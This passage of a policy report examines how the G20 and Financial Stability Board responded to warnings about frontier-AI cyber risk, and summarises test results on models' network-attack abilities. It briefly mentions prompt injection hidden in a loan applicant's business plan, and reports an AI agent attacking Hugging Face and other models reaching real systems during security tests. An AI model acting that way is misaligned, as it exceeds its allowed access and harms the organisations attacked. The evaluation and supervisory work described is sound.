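A closing statement records only what members agreed on. It would look the same whether ministers argued about frontier AI for an hour without finding common wording or never raised it. During South Africa's G20 presidency, for example, the July 2025 communiqué did not mention AI, although the annex to the October summary lists two events on AI that month, a roundtable on AI in finance and a joint G20 and G7 session on productivity and jobs. The lack of a commitment on model release at Asheville therefore does not prove that ministers rejected Bailey's request, but it leaves no agreed G20 promise that anyone can ask a government to keep.

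The dates make it hard to tell whether the letter influenced the statement. A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) dates the letter to 28 August, the Friday before the meeting. The deputies who prepared the meeting that weekend could have added a phrase in response, but they had very little time to clear a new commitment with their capitals. However, many of the recipients had colleagues on the FSB and may have known Bailey's views well before he signed the letter.

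Most of the AI wording has an obvious explanation other than the letter. The FSB had been consulting on the Sound Practices report for more than two months. The passages on growth and fraud match priorities Bessent had announced in February. The sentence on central banks concerns a question the letter did not cover.

The remaining passage is the end of the long sentence in paragraph 5, on financial sector risks and cyber resilience. The three earlier texts contain no similar wording about AI, and the passage overlaps with Bailey's letter, so if the letter changed anything in the statement, it was probably this. But British authorities had published advice on frontier AI and cyber defence in May, and the Bank of England had covered the same risks in July, so officials could have found the idea elsewhere. A draft of paragraph 5 from before 28 August would show whether the wording was already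 there.

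## What participants and observers reported about the meeting

Officials who spoke publicly at Asheville treated AI mainly as a source of growth. No public account of the meeting describes ministers discussing Bailey's letter or reports what Bailey told them. The ministers held most of their talks in private, so the letter may still have come up.

### Remarks on AI and growth

Bessent was the most optimistic. In a CNBC interview (2026) on the opening day, he raised the complaint that borrowing to build AI data centres leaves less money for everyone else (crowding out). He answered that the spending was creating "a productivity boom", which he suspected would slow inflation, perhaps within three to six months. He gave no figures. He was also defending the US bond market at the time, so he had a reason to play down the cost of the borrowing.

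At the closing press conference, a reporter asked Bessent about the American AI industry. "The US will be an AI superpower," he replied, and predicted that the country would have 80% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2028, according to BPR News' *Asheville’s G20 moment is over. Here’s what happened* (2026). That could make banks in other countries more dependent on a few American providers, which is close to the concentration Bailey had warned about.

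Bessent said AI companies had done a "horrendous job" of explaining themselves to Americans. They would have to convince people that the benefits would not all go to a small group, he added in remarks reported by AP. His criticism was about the industry's public image and who gains from AI, rather than the safety of its models. Asheville, like several nearby local governments, had passed a moratorium on data centres over concerns about water, electricity and noise.

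Warsh told the opening session that a "global investment surge" had replaced the old problem of too much saving, and that the key question was what was happening to productivity (Hong, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Says the World Is Shifting*). He does not mention AI in the published quotations, but Il Sole 24 Ore connected the speech to a theme he had raised for months, that AI was driving the cash flows behind corporate growth. The central banks' promise in the closing statement to distinguish new productive capacity from extra demand also concerns productivity.

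Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, was more measured. In *Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva’s Statement*, issued at the end of the meeting, she credited AI investment with driving growth in the US and in economies that supply the industry, such as South Korea. She also said AI was adding to energy demand while the Strait of Hormuz remained largely closed.

### Remarks on AI risk

Georgieva also came closest to raising Bailey's concerns. She named four risks to the world economy, the last being that AI's future effect on productivity and financial stability was "dogged by unknowns". She did not say whether she had cyberattacks, share prices or something else in mind. She then listed her policy priorities, none of which concerned AI.

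In his one remark about dangerous uses of AI, Bessent told reporters that President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping would discuss AI policy when they met later in September, and that more guardrails were needed to stop "non-state actors" from building their own models. This overlaps with Bailey's worry about what attackers could do with a powerful model, but Bessent was talking about a bilateral conversation with China, and about outsiders who build models rather than companies that release them.

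Other delegations' reported remarks were mostly about the war, trade and prices. Before the meeting, Britain's new chancellor, John Healey, listed his priorities as the Middle East, energy prices, the cost of living and growth, according to AJ Bell's *UK chancellor calls on G20 counterparts to 'step up'*. He did not list AI, although the British Treasury had co-signed advice to financial firms on frontier AI in May. European ministers reportedly commented on tariffs, Chinese exports, climate change and Russia. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, blamed the Iran war and American tariff disputes for much of the uncertainty holding back the world economy.

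Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, spoke publicly about trade and Russia. His central bank governor, Tiff Macklem, also attended, according to CFJC Today's *Champagne to meet U.S. counterpart Bessent at G20 ministers’ meeting* (2026). Macklem heads the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks. Claims Journal (2026) reported that when he discussed Anthropic's Mythos model in April, he said officials had "work to do" in judging how serious the threat was compared with private credit or the energy crisis. Apart from Bailey, Macklem was probably the governor at Asheville most prepared to discuss frontier AI in detail.

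Less is on record about the Asian delegations. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said she had told her colleagues how arbitrary export restrictions on critical minerals were hurting the world economy. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman led the Indian delegation. Bessent described a "robust meeting" with Governor Pan of China's central bank on the eve of the talks but declined to give details. These accounts don't show whether Japan, India or China raised AI in the sessions.

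### The subjects that took up the meeting

Trade imbalances came first. China's exports had risen 23.9% in the year to July, and its goods surplus with the European Union had grown 15% in 2025 to €360.6 billion, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said he had warned other countries that American tariffs would divert Chinese goods to their markets. He called this a problem for everyone except the US, which had already acted, and told the others they now had to respond. Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, accepted that China was a major source of the imbalances but said Europe and the US also had a role in correcting them. Georgieva told reporters that Chinese officials recognised the need to act but wanted other countries to act too, for instance by having the US reduce its budget deficit.

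The argument continued into the drafting of the closing text, where China rejected four paragraphs. According to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language article *G20 Maliye Bakanları Toplantısı, ortak bildiride mutabakata varılamadan tamamlandı*, a US Treasury official had told the American press that the hosts were working hard on a communiqué but wanted it to reflect "America First" priorities, and would not mind if the talks failed. The official said the US wanted those priorities reflected on global imbalances and sovereign debt, which suggests that the negotiators spent their effort on these subjects.

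Kirton noted that Bessent wanted other governments to sanction more banks over Iran and spoke of using "financial violence if we have to". Bessent reported some common ground with China, which agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that ships should pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz. Axios' *G20 economies share problems with different solutions* (2026) cited Bailey's letter only for its description of the Iran war as a "substantial supply shock".

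Russia's presence took up time and caused tension. Champagne said the attendance of Anton Siluanov, the Russian finance minister, had "created a lot of discomfort around the table", and Dombrovskis said this was no time to normalise relations with Russia. Siluanov met Bessent on the Monday. Bessent defended the invitation, saying the war in Ukraine could not end unless the two sides talked.

### Press access

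Along with some national reporters, the US hosts kept out two local outlets, Asheville Watchdog and Mountain Xpress, which did not receive credentials. When asked on CNBC whether this had been his decision, Bessent did not answer directly and said the important thing was that 300 reporters had come.

Those reporters saw little of the meeting. BPR News reported that the organisers kept most of them in a media centre away from the hotel, except for a few public events. Only members of an official press pool could watch the formal sessions, and only for a short preview. On the final day the organisers also closed a lunch with Senator Ted Budd that they had advertised as open to the press.

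The public record therefore consists mostly of what officials chose to tell reporters, which shows what they wanted to emphasise but is poor evidence of what they discussed. The refusals probably made the record less informative, because the excluded newspapers have specialist economics reporters who might have asked about Bailey's letter. Those papers could still report on the meeting, and Kirton and Kanth both cite *New York Times* coverage of it.

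In April, journalists learned that Mythos had come up at a closed meeting of FSB representatives and had featured heavily in conversations at the IMF and World Bank meetings that week. There is no similar report from Asheville, which weakly suggests that frontier AI was not a major subject there.

### The innovation ministers in Chapel Hill

The G20's innovation ministers began meeting in Chapel Hill as the finance ministers were finishing in Asheville. The Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the innovation meeting on 1 and 2 September. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) listed leaders from the frontier model developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the participants, along with leaders from Nvidia, Palantir, Tesla, SpaceX and the fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

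This meeting ended in full agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had accepted the statement, according to IANS (2026), and China took part. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), he called it "a historic moment of unity". The ministers had made agreement easier by leaving most decisions to each government. In their closing statement (G20, 2026), they asked each government to set its own rules and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though they left room for international talks. Bailey had asked for steps to support safe release "on a global basis".

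The statement covers innovation policy, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Ministers repeatedly used "secure and trustworthy" but did not define it or propose a test that models should pass. They wrote that market competition alongside standards could help produce such models, and that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Competition can reward developers of reliable products, but it does much less about cyberattacks, because the bank that is attacked is not the customer who chose the model.

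Ministers set out their approach to regulation in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the principles, governments should apply each sector's existing rules where they can, and add new ones only for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They should also consider the benefits lost when rules delay the use of a technology. Banking supervisors, for example, would handle a bank's use of AI, much as they do now.

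Japanese coverage was headlined *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*, and AsiaOne described the meeting as Washington's chance to argue for a hands-off approach. The principles lean toward that approach, but they don't rule out new regulation. Bailey had said that many countries had no protocols for overseeing the release of advanced models. A government could reasonably call that a gap in its existing laws and write a rule to fill it while still following the principles.

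Ministers also adopted AI Prosperity Objectives, which the G20 (2026) published with the statement. The objectives cover training, apprenticeships and AI literacy, and companies and universities support them voluntarily. The White House gave no funding commitments, deadlines or means of enforcement for them.

Kirton, writing for the G20 Research Group, concluded from his count of commitments that the finance ministers had largely left AI to the innovation ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill. He was right about most AI issues. The innovation ministers wrote far more about AI than the finance ministers did, and developers attended their meeting. But they did not mention financial stability, cyberattacks or frontier models in their statement, the Carolina Principles or the AI Prosperity Objectives, and neither meeting addressed Bailey's two warnings. The finance ministers' statement does not refer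 to the Chapel Hill meeting, so there is no sign that they deliberately left any AI issues to it.

### Explanations for the ministers' response

No minister has publicly explained why the Asheville statement contains so little of what Bailey asked for. Observers and the documents suggest several reasons, all of which could have contributed.

**The focus on growth helps to explain why AI appears in the statement mostly as an opportunity.** Bessent opened the meeting by complaining of years of "mission creep" in the G20. Axios reported that the US had dropped much of the earlier work on climate change and inequality, which frustrated European delegations. Bessent took the same message to American executives and called for lighter financial regulation, according to Axios' *Scott Bessent's message to the G20* (2026). Warsh added that "growth is a choice, too".

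It does not explain every omission. Financial sector issues were on the American agenda, and leverage in share markets is a traditional subject for finance ministers. Bailey had also presented safe release as good for growth. The ministers included financial literacy and mentioned the US government's "Trump Accounts", so they also had room for a sentence on hedge funds or cloud providers.

**Ministers left the work to the FSB.** The FSB had been collecting information about Mythos from its members since April, and ministers supported its work in the statement. Finance ministers are poorly placed to write advice on patching software, so it would make sense for them to wait for people who know more.

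This accounts well for the lack of technical detail on cyber risk, but less well for the silence on model release. Bailey had asked governments to act on release because the FSB could not do it for them. The ministers' other requests to the FSB also suggest different priorities. They looked forward to six pieces of FSB work across the US Treasury text. Two were about modernising financial regulation: a review of what each country was doing and a set of guiding principles. None was about attacks that use frontier AI.

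The deputies had only a weekend to respond to Bailey's letter, and they were already in a difficult negotiation with China. They could hardly have agreed on a common approach to licensing AI models in that time.

Lack of time is a fair excuse for the missing detail, but officials had been talking about Mythos since April and could have prepared a general sentence on frontier AI before the letter arrived. The excuse no longer applied when ministers met again in Bangkok, six weeks after Asheville.

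**Governments, above all the US, did not want to regulate AI.** Bessent had argued for lighter rules in finance well before the meeting. In a U.S. Treasury press release, he described moving financial regulation away from "a posture focused on constraint". In May, at the end of a series of meetings with industry, he said that "countries that deploy this technology most effectively" would shape the next era of growth (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, 2026). The finance ministers similarly predicted that economies which embrace AI will set the pace of growth. The next day, with the innovation ministers, the US secured a text that favours existing rules and national control.

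American policy did include some controls on AI, though. The administration had restricted access to Mythos, and Bessent wanted guardrails against non-state actors. He seems to have accepted controls on powerful models when the US could set them alone or negotiate them directly with China, but he showed no interest in a shared G20 commitment that could constrain American companies. This best explains why the statement contains nothing on model release, though it accounts for less of the other governments' behavior. Several had reasons to want more protection from models built in the US, but none is on record asking for it at Asheville.

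## FSB and G20 work on AI after the meeting

The US presidency of the G20 asked the FSB for one piece of work on AI, the Sound Practices report, which was the only AI document that ministers named at Asheville. The FSB published the final version on 15 October, but had drafted it and consulted on it before Bailey wrote his August letter. In November the FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027, but had not yet decided which new documents it would produce.

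### How the Sound Practices report came about

AI was on the FSB's agenda before frontier models became an urgent concern for finance officials. In November 2025 its members approved a programme for 2026 that included work for the coming US presidency of the G20. The FSB listed "Digital innovation and Artificial Intelligence" among its priorities when it published the programme in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

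The US made the request even though Bessent had left AI off the list of finance priorities he published that same month. It wanted firms to adopt AI, and a voluntary guide to adopting it serves that aim without requiring any country to write a rule. American officials also played a large part in the work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for it. She called the planned final version "a US G20 deliverable" and said members had worked on an accelerated timetable, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of Singapore's central bank, led the group on AI.

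The FSB's Plenary welcomed the draft in London on 1 June, when the FSB (2026) said ministers and governors would receive the final report in October. The consultation ran from 10 June to 22 July. The FSB (2026) asked respondents seven questions, including whether the practices could accommodate newer types of AI and whether they struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents. It also asked for more case studies, particularly from firms other than banks.

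### The 12 practices and how a bank might apply them

The first four practices cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, the next six cover how it manages risk when developing and using a particular system, and the last two cover cyber risk, other technology risks and outside suppliers. The FSB wrote the practices mainly for boards and senior managers.

Suppose a medium-sized bank wants to use an outside developer's model to assess small-business loan applications. Under the first group, the board would decide whether to use AI for this, and on what scale. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) described the role of the board and senior management as pivotal. Under the final report, they should match the use of AI to the firm's business model and risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to take) and make clear who is responsible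 for what, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report. The board might let the model recommend loans of up to $50,000 but not reject applications, and make one executive answerable for the results.

The bank would then assess the risk of this particular use. A mistake in lending could ruin a customer or leave the bank with bad loans, while a mistake would do little harm if the bank used the same model to summarise minutes of internal meetings. The bank would also check the data. If its past loan records included few restaurants, for instance, the model's advice on restaurants would deserve less trust. The practices also cover whether the firm can explain an AI system's decisions and whether people oversee it. A loan officer would need to be able to tell an applicant why the model had advised against a loan, and to overrule it.

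The last two practices deal with attacks and suppliers. A dishonest applicant might hide instructions to the model in an uploaded business plan, so the bank would test for this and limit which systems the model can reach. The bank would also plan for the developer changing the model with little notice or going offline for a week, perhaps by keeping enough trained staff to assess urgent applications by hand.

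A small lender with a single chatbot would not need all of these practices. The FSB included case studies from real firms to show how to apply them, in some cases in proportion to a firm's size or risk. The case studies are good evidence that the practices are workable, but weaker evidence that they prevent losses, because firms are more likely to offer examples that went well.

### Objections from industry and campaigners

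Respondents disagreed mainly over how binding the practices should be. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-market firms, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks. It welcomed the recognition that a firm may also take a risk by not adopting AI. But it wanted the final report to stay "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral", and opposed turning the practices or the case studies into prescriptive requirements.

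Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected by contrast that a non-binding "menu" left firms without a clear idea of what the authorities expected of them. It found the practices comprehensive, mostly clear and logically ordered, from governance to suppliers. It accepted that the FSB's mandate limits what the board can require, but wanted practices that were "operationally effective rather than aspirational".

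Both had a point. AI changes quickly, so a detailed rule written in 2026 might describe systems that nobody uses by 2028, and a method that suits a global bank could be a pointless expense for a small insurer. But a bank could adopt the four cheapest practices, ignore the other eight and still truthfully say that it had used the FSB's guidance. The firms with the weakest controls are also the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

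*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026), said the practices were still likely to influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their own controls with them. Bank examiners can now use the practices as a list of questions about AI. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to emphasise this influence, but supervisors have often used international guidance in this way.

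The FSB said it had taken the feedback into account and published an overview of the responses. GFMA got what it wanted on the main dispute. The final report still contains 12 voluntary practices, which the FSB presented as a practical toolbox for firms to build into their existing controls. The FSB strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult the report and committed to revising it as the technology changes.

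The FSB usually exerts influence through peer pressure, which works poorly for the AI practices because they are not an international standard and are addressed to firms, so no finance ministry can fall behind on them. The FSB's 2023 recommendations on crypto-assets, by contrast, were addressed to national authorities, and a review it published in October 2025 found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had carried them out.

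### What the report leaves out

Bailey's August warning was about attackers who use frontier AI, whereas the Sound Practices report is about firms' own use of AI. The FSB acknowledged in June that it had not developed the practices specifically for the risks of frontier models, though it said several of them would help firms respond. Attackers can use AI against a bank that doesn't use it. The fast patching and recovery that Bailey asked for concern all of a bank's computers, including those that run decades-old software, so guidance on adopting AI can help only indirectly.

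The report is more useful to a bank that wants to defend itself with AI. A bank that lets a frontier model search its payment software for flaws is adopting AI, so most of the 12 practices apply. Someone has to authorise the search, limit what the model can change, and check each proposed patch before it goes live.

The practices deal with suppliers one firm at a time. A bank can negotiate a good contract with its AI provider and arrange a backup. But if 40 other banks choose the same backup and the main provider fails, they will all turn to the backup at once. Bailey was concerned with this kind of shared dependence. No bank can see it from its own contracts, so authorities would have to collect information from many firms to find it.

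The report also does not meet Bailey's request to governments on the release of models. The FSB wrote it for "all types of financial institutions", for which AI developers are mostly suppliers. A bank can decline to buy a model it considers unsafe, but this does not stop the developer from releasing the model or a criminal from using it.

### Bailey's October letter and the Bangkok meeting

Bailey's next letter appeared on 12 October alongside a package of reports. The FSB's press release, as reproduced by Basar, singles out three risks: volatile government bond markets, weaknesses in private credit, and AI. AI in effect replaced asset valuations, the third risk on Bailey's April list. The press release does not mention leverage in share markets, which had been the newer part of his market warning six weeks earlier.

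The FSB said that "safe adoption of AI across the financial system" would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027 because the technology was developing so fast. Its press release includes no new AI project or deadline. The FSB was more specific about stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Bailey attached a separate note on them, which outlined further work on monitoring cross-border risks, sharing information and helping countries carry out the 2023 recommendations.

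In August the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had highlighted Bailey's call for "safe and responsible model release and deployment", a request to governments. Its October press release referred only to safe adoption, which depends on banks, insurers and their supervisors. Adoption falls well within the FSB's mandate, but model release mostly does not. The change suggests that the FSB was concentrating on the part of the problem its own members could deal with, though a press release is only a summary and does not prove that Bailey had dropped his request.

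Two of the other reports in the package were about how authorities make rules. One assessed whether the FSB designs its policies in a way that helps countries carry them out. The other proposed principles for modernising financial regulation and supervision, meant to help members make their frameworks more effective, efficient and forward-looking. The FSB dates the consultation on these principles to 14 October. A government could cite them to support adding checks on AI providers or cutting rules it considers a burden on growth. Bessent's record suggests that the US would emphasise cutting rules. In June, however, FSB members had described the aim as supporting growth "without compromising resilience", and loosening the rules on cyber defences would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

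Ministers and governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, three days after the FSB published the letter. The Sound Practices report was already complete, so their response could not change its contents. Of Bailey's August requests, the one on model release most needed a decision from governments, but the report contained nothing on that subject for ministers to approve. The letter and the reports show what the FSB put before the ministers but do not record what they decided.

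### What FSB members agreed on in June and November

The August letter was Bailey's own, but FSB members already shared much of his concern. After the June plenary, the FSB reported that the unveiling of powerful frontier models had worried regulators and market participants. It said that such models "may sharply increase cyber risks", and that rushed or poor patching could add to the problems. Members also feared that "a combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities". Bailey used nearly the same wording in August.

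Bailey later added a warning about leverage in share markets and a request about when developers should release models. In June, members' concern about leverage was limited to government bond markets, and the FSB's account of the plenary does not mention the timing of model releases. There is therefore less evidence that members agreed on these two additions.

The Plenary met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. 日本時事新聞 reported that members thought the arrival of advanced AI models had raised risks in the financial system. This is firmer than the wording in June, which used "may", and it carries more weight than a letter from the chair because it comes from the Plenary. Members also expected rapid adoption of AI to bring large gains in productivity and growth.

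They discussed three further pieces of work related to AI:

- **Operational resilience**, which means keeping systems and services running through a disruption. This is the closest to Bailey's warnings about cyberattacks and shared providers.
- **AI and fraud**, which ministers had raised at Asheville, though they had looked to the Financial Action Task Force rather than the FSB.
- **Updating earlier FSB documents** to take account of recent developments in AI.

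The FSB also noted that countries use different terms for AI, including "superintelligence". A global approach to releasing frontier models would first have to define which models it covered, though the differences in terms may be a minor matter of drafting.

A year earlier, in Riyadh, members had worried that high valuations, especially of AI-related securities, could lead to a sharp fall in prices. In Basel they were more concerned about the rapid growth of debt that pays for AI investment. If a company sells shares to fund a data centre that earns less than expected, the shareholders lose money but the company owes them nothing. If it borrows $10 billion at 6% instead, it owes $600 million a year in interest however much the data centre earns. If the data centre brings in only $400 million a year, the company has to find another $200 million a year before it repays any of the loan. If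 it cannot, it defaults, and its lenders, which may include private credit funds and insurers, lose money.

Bailey had mentioned this in his April letter, and by November the wider membership was concerned about it too. Members again discussed leveraged trading in government bonds by hedge funds and other non-bank firms, and considered consulting the public on ways to measure how fragile this trading is. They also reviewed how far countries had carried out the 2025 recommendations on non-bank leverage, which the Asheville statement had not mentioned.

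日本時事新聞's account does not mention leverage in share markets or the release of models. It may have omitted them, but those two topics were probably not prominent in what the FSB published, since the account is detailed enough to cover reinsurance and auditing standards.

### Work from before and after the August letter

The FSB would have produced much of its autumn work even without Bailey's letter or the Asheville meeting. The table covers its work on AI and related work on regulation and leverage.

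| Work | Begun before or after the August letter | Who asked for it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Practices report | Before | US presidency | Final version published on 15 October |
| Principles for modernising regulation | Before | US presidency | Draft published for consultation in October |
| Monitoring of frontier AI | Before, after Mythos appeared in April | FSB | Continuing |
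| Measuring leveraged trading in government bonds | Before | FSB | Members have discussed a public consultation |
| Operational resilience | Before in general; AI-related additions discussed in November | FSB | Under discussion |
| AI and fraud | Discussed in November | FSB | Under discussion |
| Updating earlier documents for AI | Discussed in November | FSB | Under discussion |

The United States had requested the two finished or nearly finished items at the top of the table, and neither was designed to deal with attacks by frontier AI. The work closest to Bailey's cyber warning came from the FSB itself, and most of it was still under discussion. Even the November discussion of operational resilience partly continued older plans, because the FSB had already included the topic in the priorities it published in February.

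The work on fraud and on updating older documents is the most likely to be new since August, but the order of events does not show that the letter caused even this work. FSB members had been worried about frontier AI since the spring, and new models kept appearing during the autumn. It is also hard to separate what ministers wanted from what the FSB chose to do, because the same institutions send people to both the G20 Finance Track and the FSB. The clearest evidence on this point is that ministers made no request to the FSB on frontier AI at Asheville, but FSB members still put AI on the agenda for 2027.

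One older project could matter for AI, although the FSB did not start it for that reason. In February it began a review of how it prepares for financial crises, led by Andrea Enria, the former head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank. In November members agreed to connect that preparation more closely to the weaknesses they identify. The existing international standard, from 2011, covers how authorities wind up a failing financial firm. A cyberattack could stop a bank from making payments even though it has plenty of money, and the authorities would then need to restore its systems rather than wind it up.

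### The Miami summit and the British presidency

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Bailey's request on model release is better suited to them than to finance ministers, because leaders can instruct the ministries responsible for technology and national security. But they will meet under the same American presidency and can draw on the innovation ministers' Chapel Hill statement, which favours national rules. If the leaders asked governments to cooperate on the release of frontier models, they would go beyond anything in the Asheville or Chapel Hill statements.

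Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and FSB members have already discussed which reports to prepare for it. This may help Bailey, because the British Treasury signed advice on frontier AI in May and he works with its officials regularly as Governor of the Bank of England. But a presidency can only set the agenda, and the US and China would still have to agree to any communiqué.

The FSB's members have chosen AI, global stablecoins, non-bank finance and cross-border payments as their four priorities for the year. The FSB plans to publish the full work programme early in 2027. The programme should show which of the AI projects discussed in Basel will go ahead, and when the FSB will revise the 12 practices.

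## Tests, incidents and supervisors' assessments of AI cyber risk

Bailey cited no data when he warned in August that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, but plenty of evidence existed by then and more has appeared since. Tests support him well on what the models can do. Attackers also used AI more in the autumn, though mostly against weaknesses that organisations could have fixed. There is least evidence on whether an attack using AI could stop a well-defended bank from operating, or several banks at once, which is the question that matters most to finance ministers.

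### Tests of frontier models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release, and has published detailed results from two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it must attack a whole simulated network, moving from machine to machine and recovering when a step fails.

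Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

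Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same range in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), so Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could do so. Ten attempts are too few to say which model was better, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

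AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task, measured in human experts' time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. As of February, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more.

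In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests from AISI, developers and others. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, mainly in writing code that exploits a known flaw. It saw less evidence of a jump in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

For one of those tests, Anthropic collected 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital assets) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. It reported that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested. This should worry people who keep money in such contracts, but it is weaker evidence about banks, because the contracts all had flaws that someone had already found, and a bank can often stop or reverse a suspicious payment.

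The strongest result came three months after the Asheville meeting. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Yet it had nearly completed The Last Ones in an earlier comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. OpenAI's best models therefore improved greatly between Bailey's letter and December.

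The newest model was also cheap to run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve Zero Energy, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. This bears on Bailey's point about economics, because an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts at $168 each, though a real campaign would have other costs.

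### How far the results apply to a bank

AISI's two older ranges were easy targets in important ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

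Zero Energy partly addresses this, since it had automated security controls. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold. A large bank has people watching its network, and they may well notice an intruder that needs 15 hours and generates a lot of detectable activity. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking into a network separately from moving around inside it.

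The results could also understate the danger. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the most that a model can do. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of tests that includes attacks on real web vulnerabilities and on networks like those of large companies, provides some evidence on defences. The tested systems completed a meaningful share of the tasks, and some changed their attack code to get past defences on the target machine. These conditions are closer to a bank's, but still very different from facing an experienced team that is trying to remove the attacker.

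AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. Users of the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would face refusals and monitoring, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to security users it has approved. The company rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level, and AISI said its results supported that rating. The rating is more believable because it limits whom OpenAI can sell the full version to, though the company might also like to advertise a powerful product.

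Safeguards offer less protection when anyone can download a model and modify it. The Decoder reported that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in AISI's tests by about four months on single tasks and seven on cyber ranges. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. If a seven-month lag held, criminals could have an unrestricted model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps on the same schedule, so this date is a rough guide.

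### Attacks and near misses

OpenAI called its agent's July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" to itself and the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means. Nobody had set out to attack the affected organisations, so the incidents are weak evidence of what criminals could do to a bank.

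Evidence of deliberate attacks came later. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the centre blamed software that security professionals originally designed to test their own defences, and that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

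The NCSC's description of the tools closely matches Bailey's warning. It said they work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively and cost little to run against many targets. But it also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, that the tools were noisy and so easy to detect, and that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following standard advice. AI, then, was making ordinary attacks more common rather than defeating good defences. A large bank that patches promptly is better protected than the small software firm that supplies it.

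Three weeks earlier, officials had said they saw no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because the attackers in the November cases used old weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or key, rather than the flaws that frontier models had just found.

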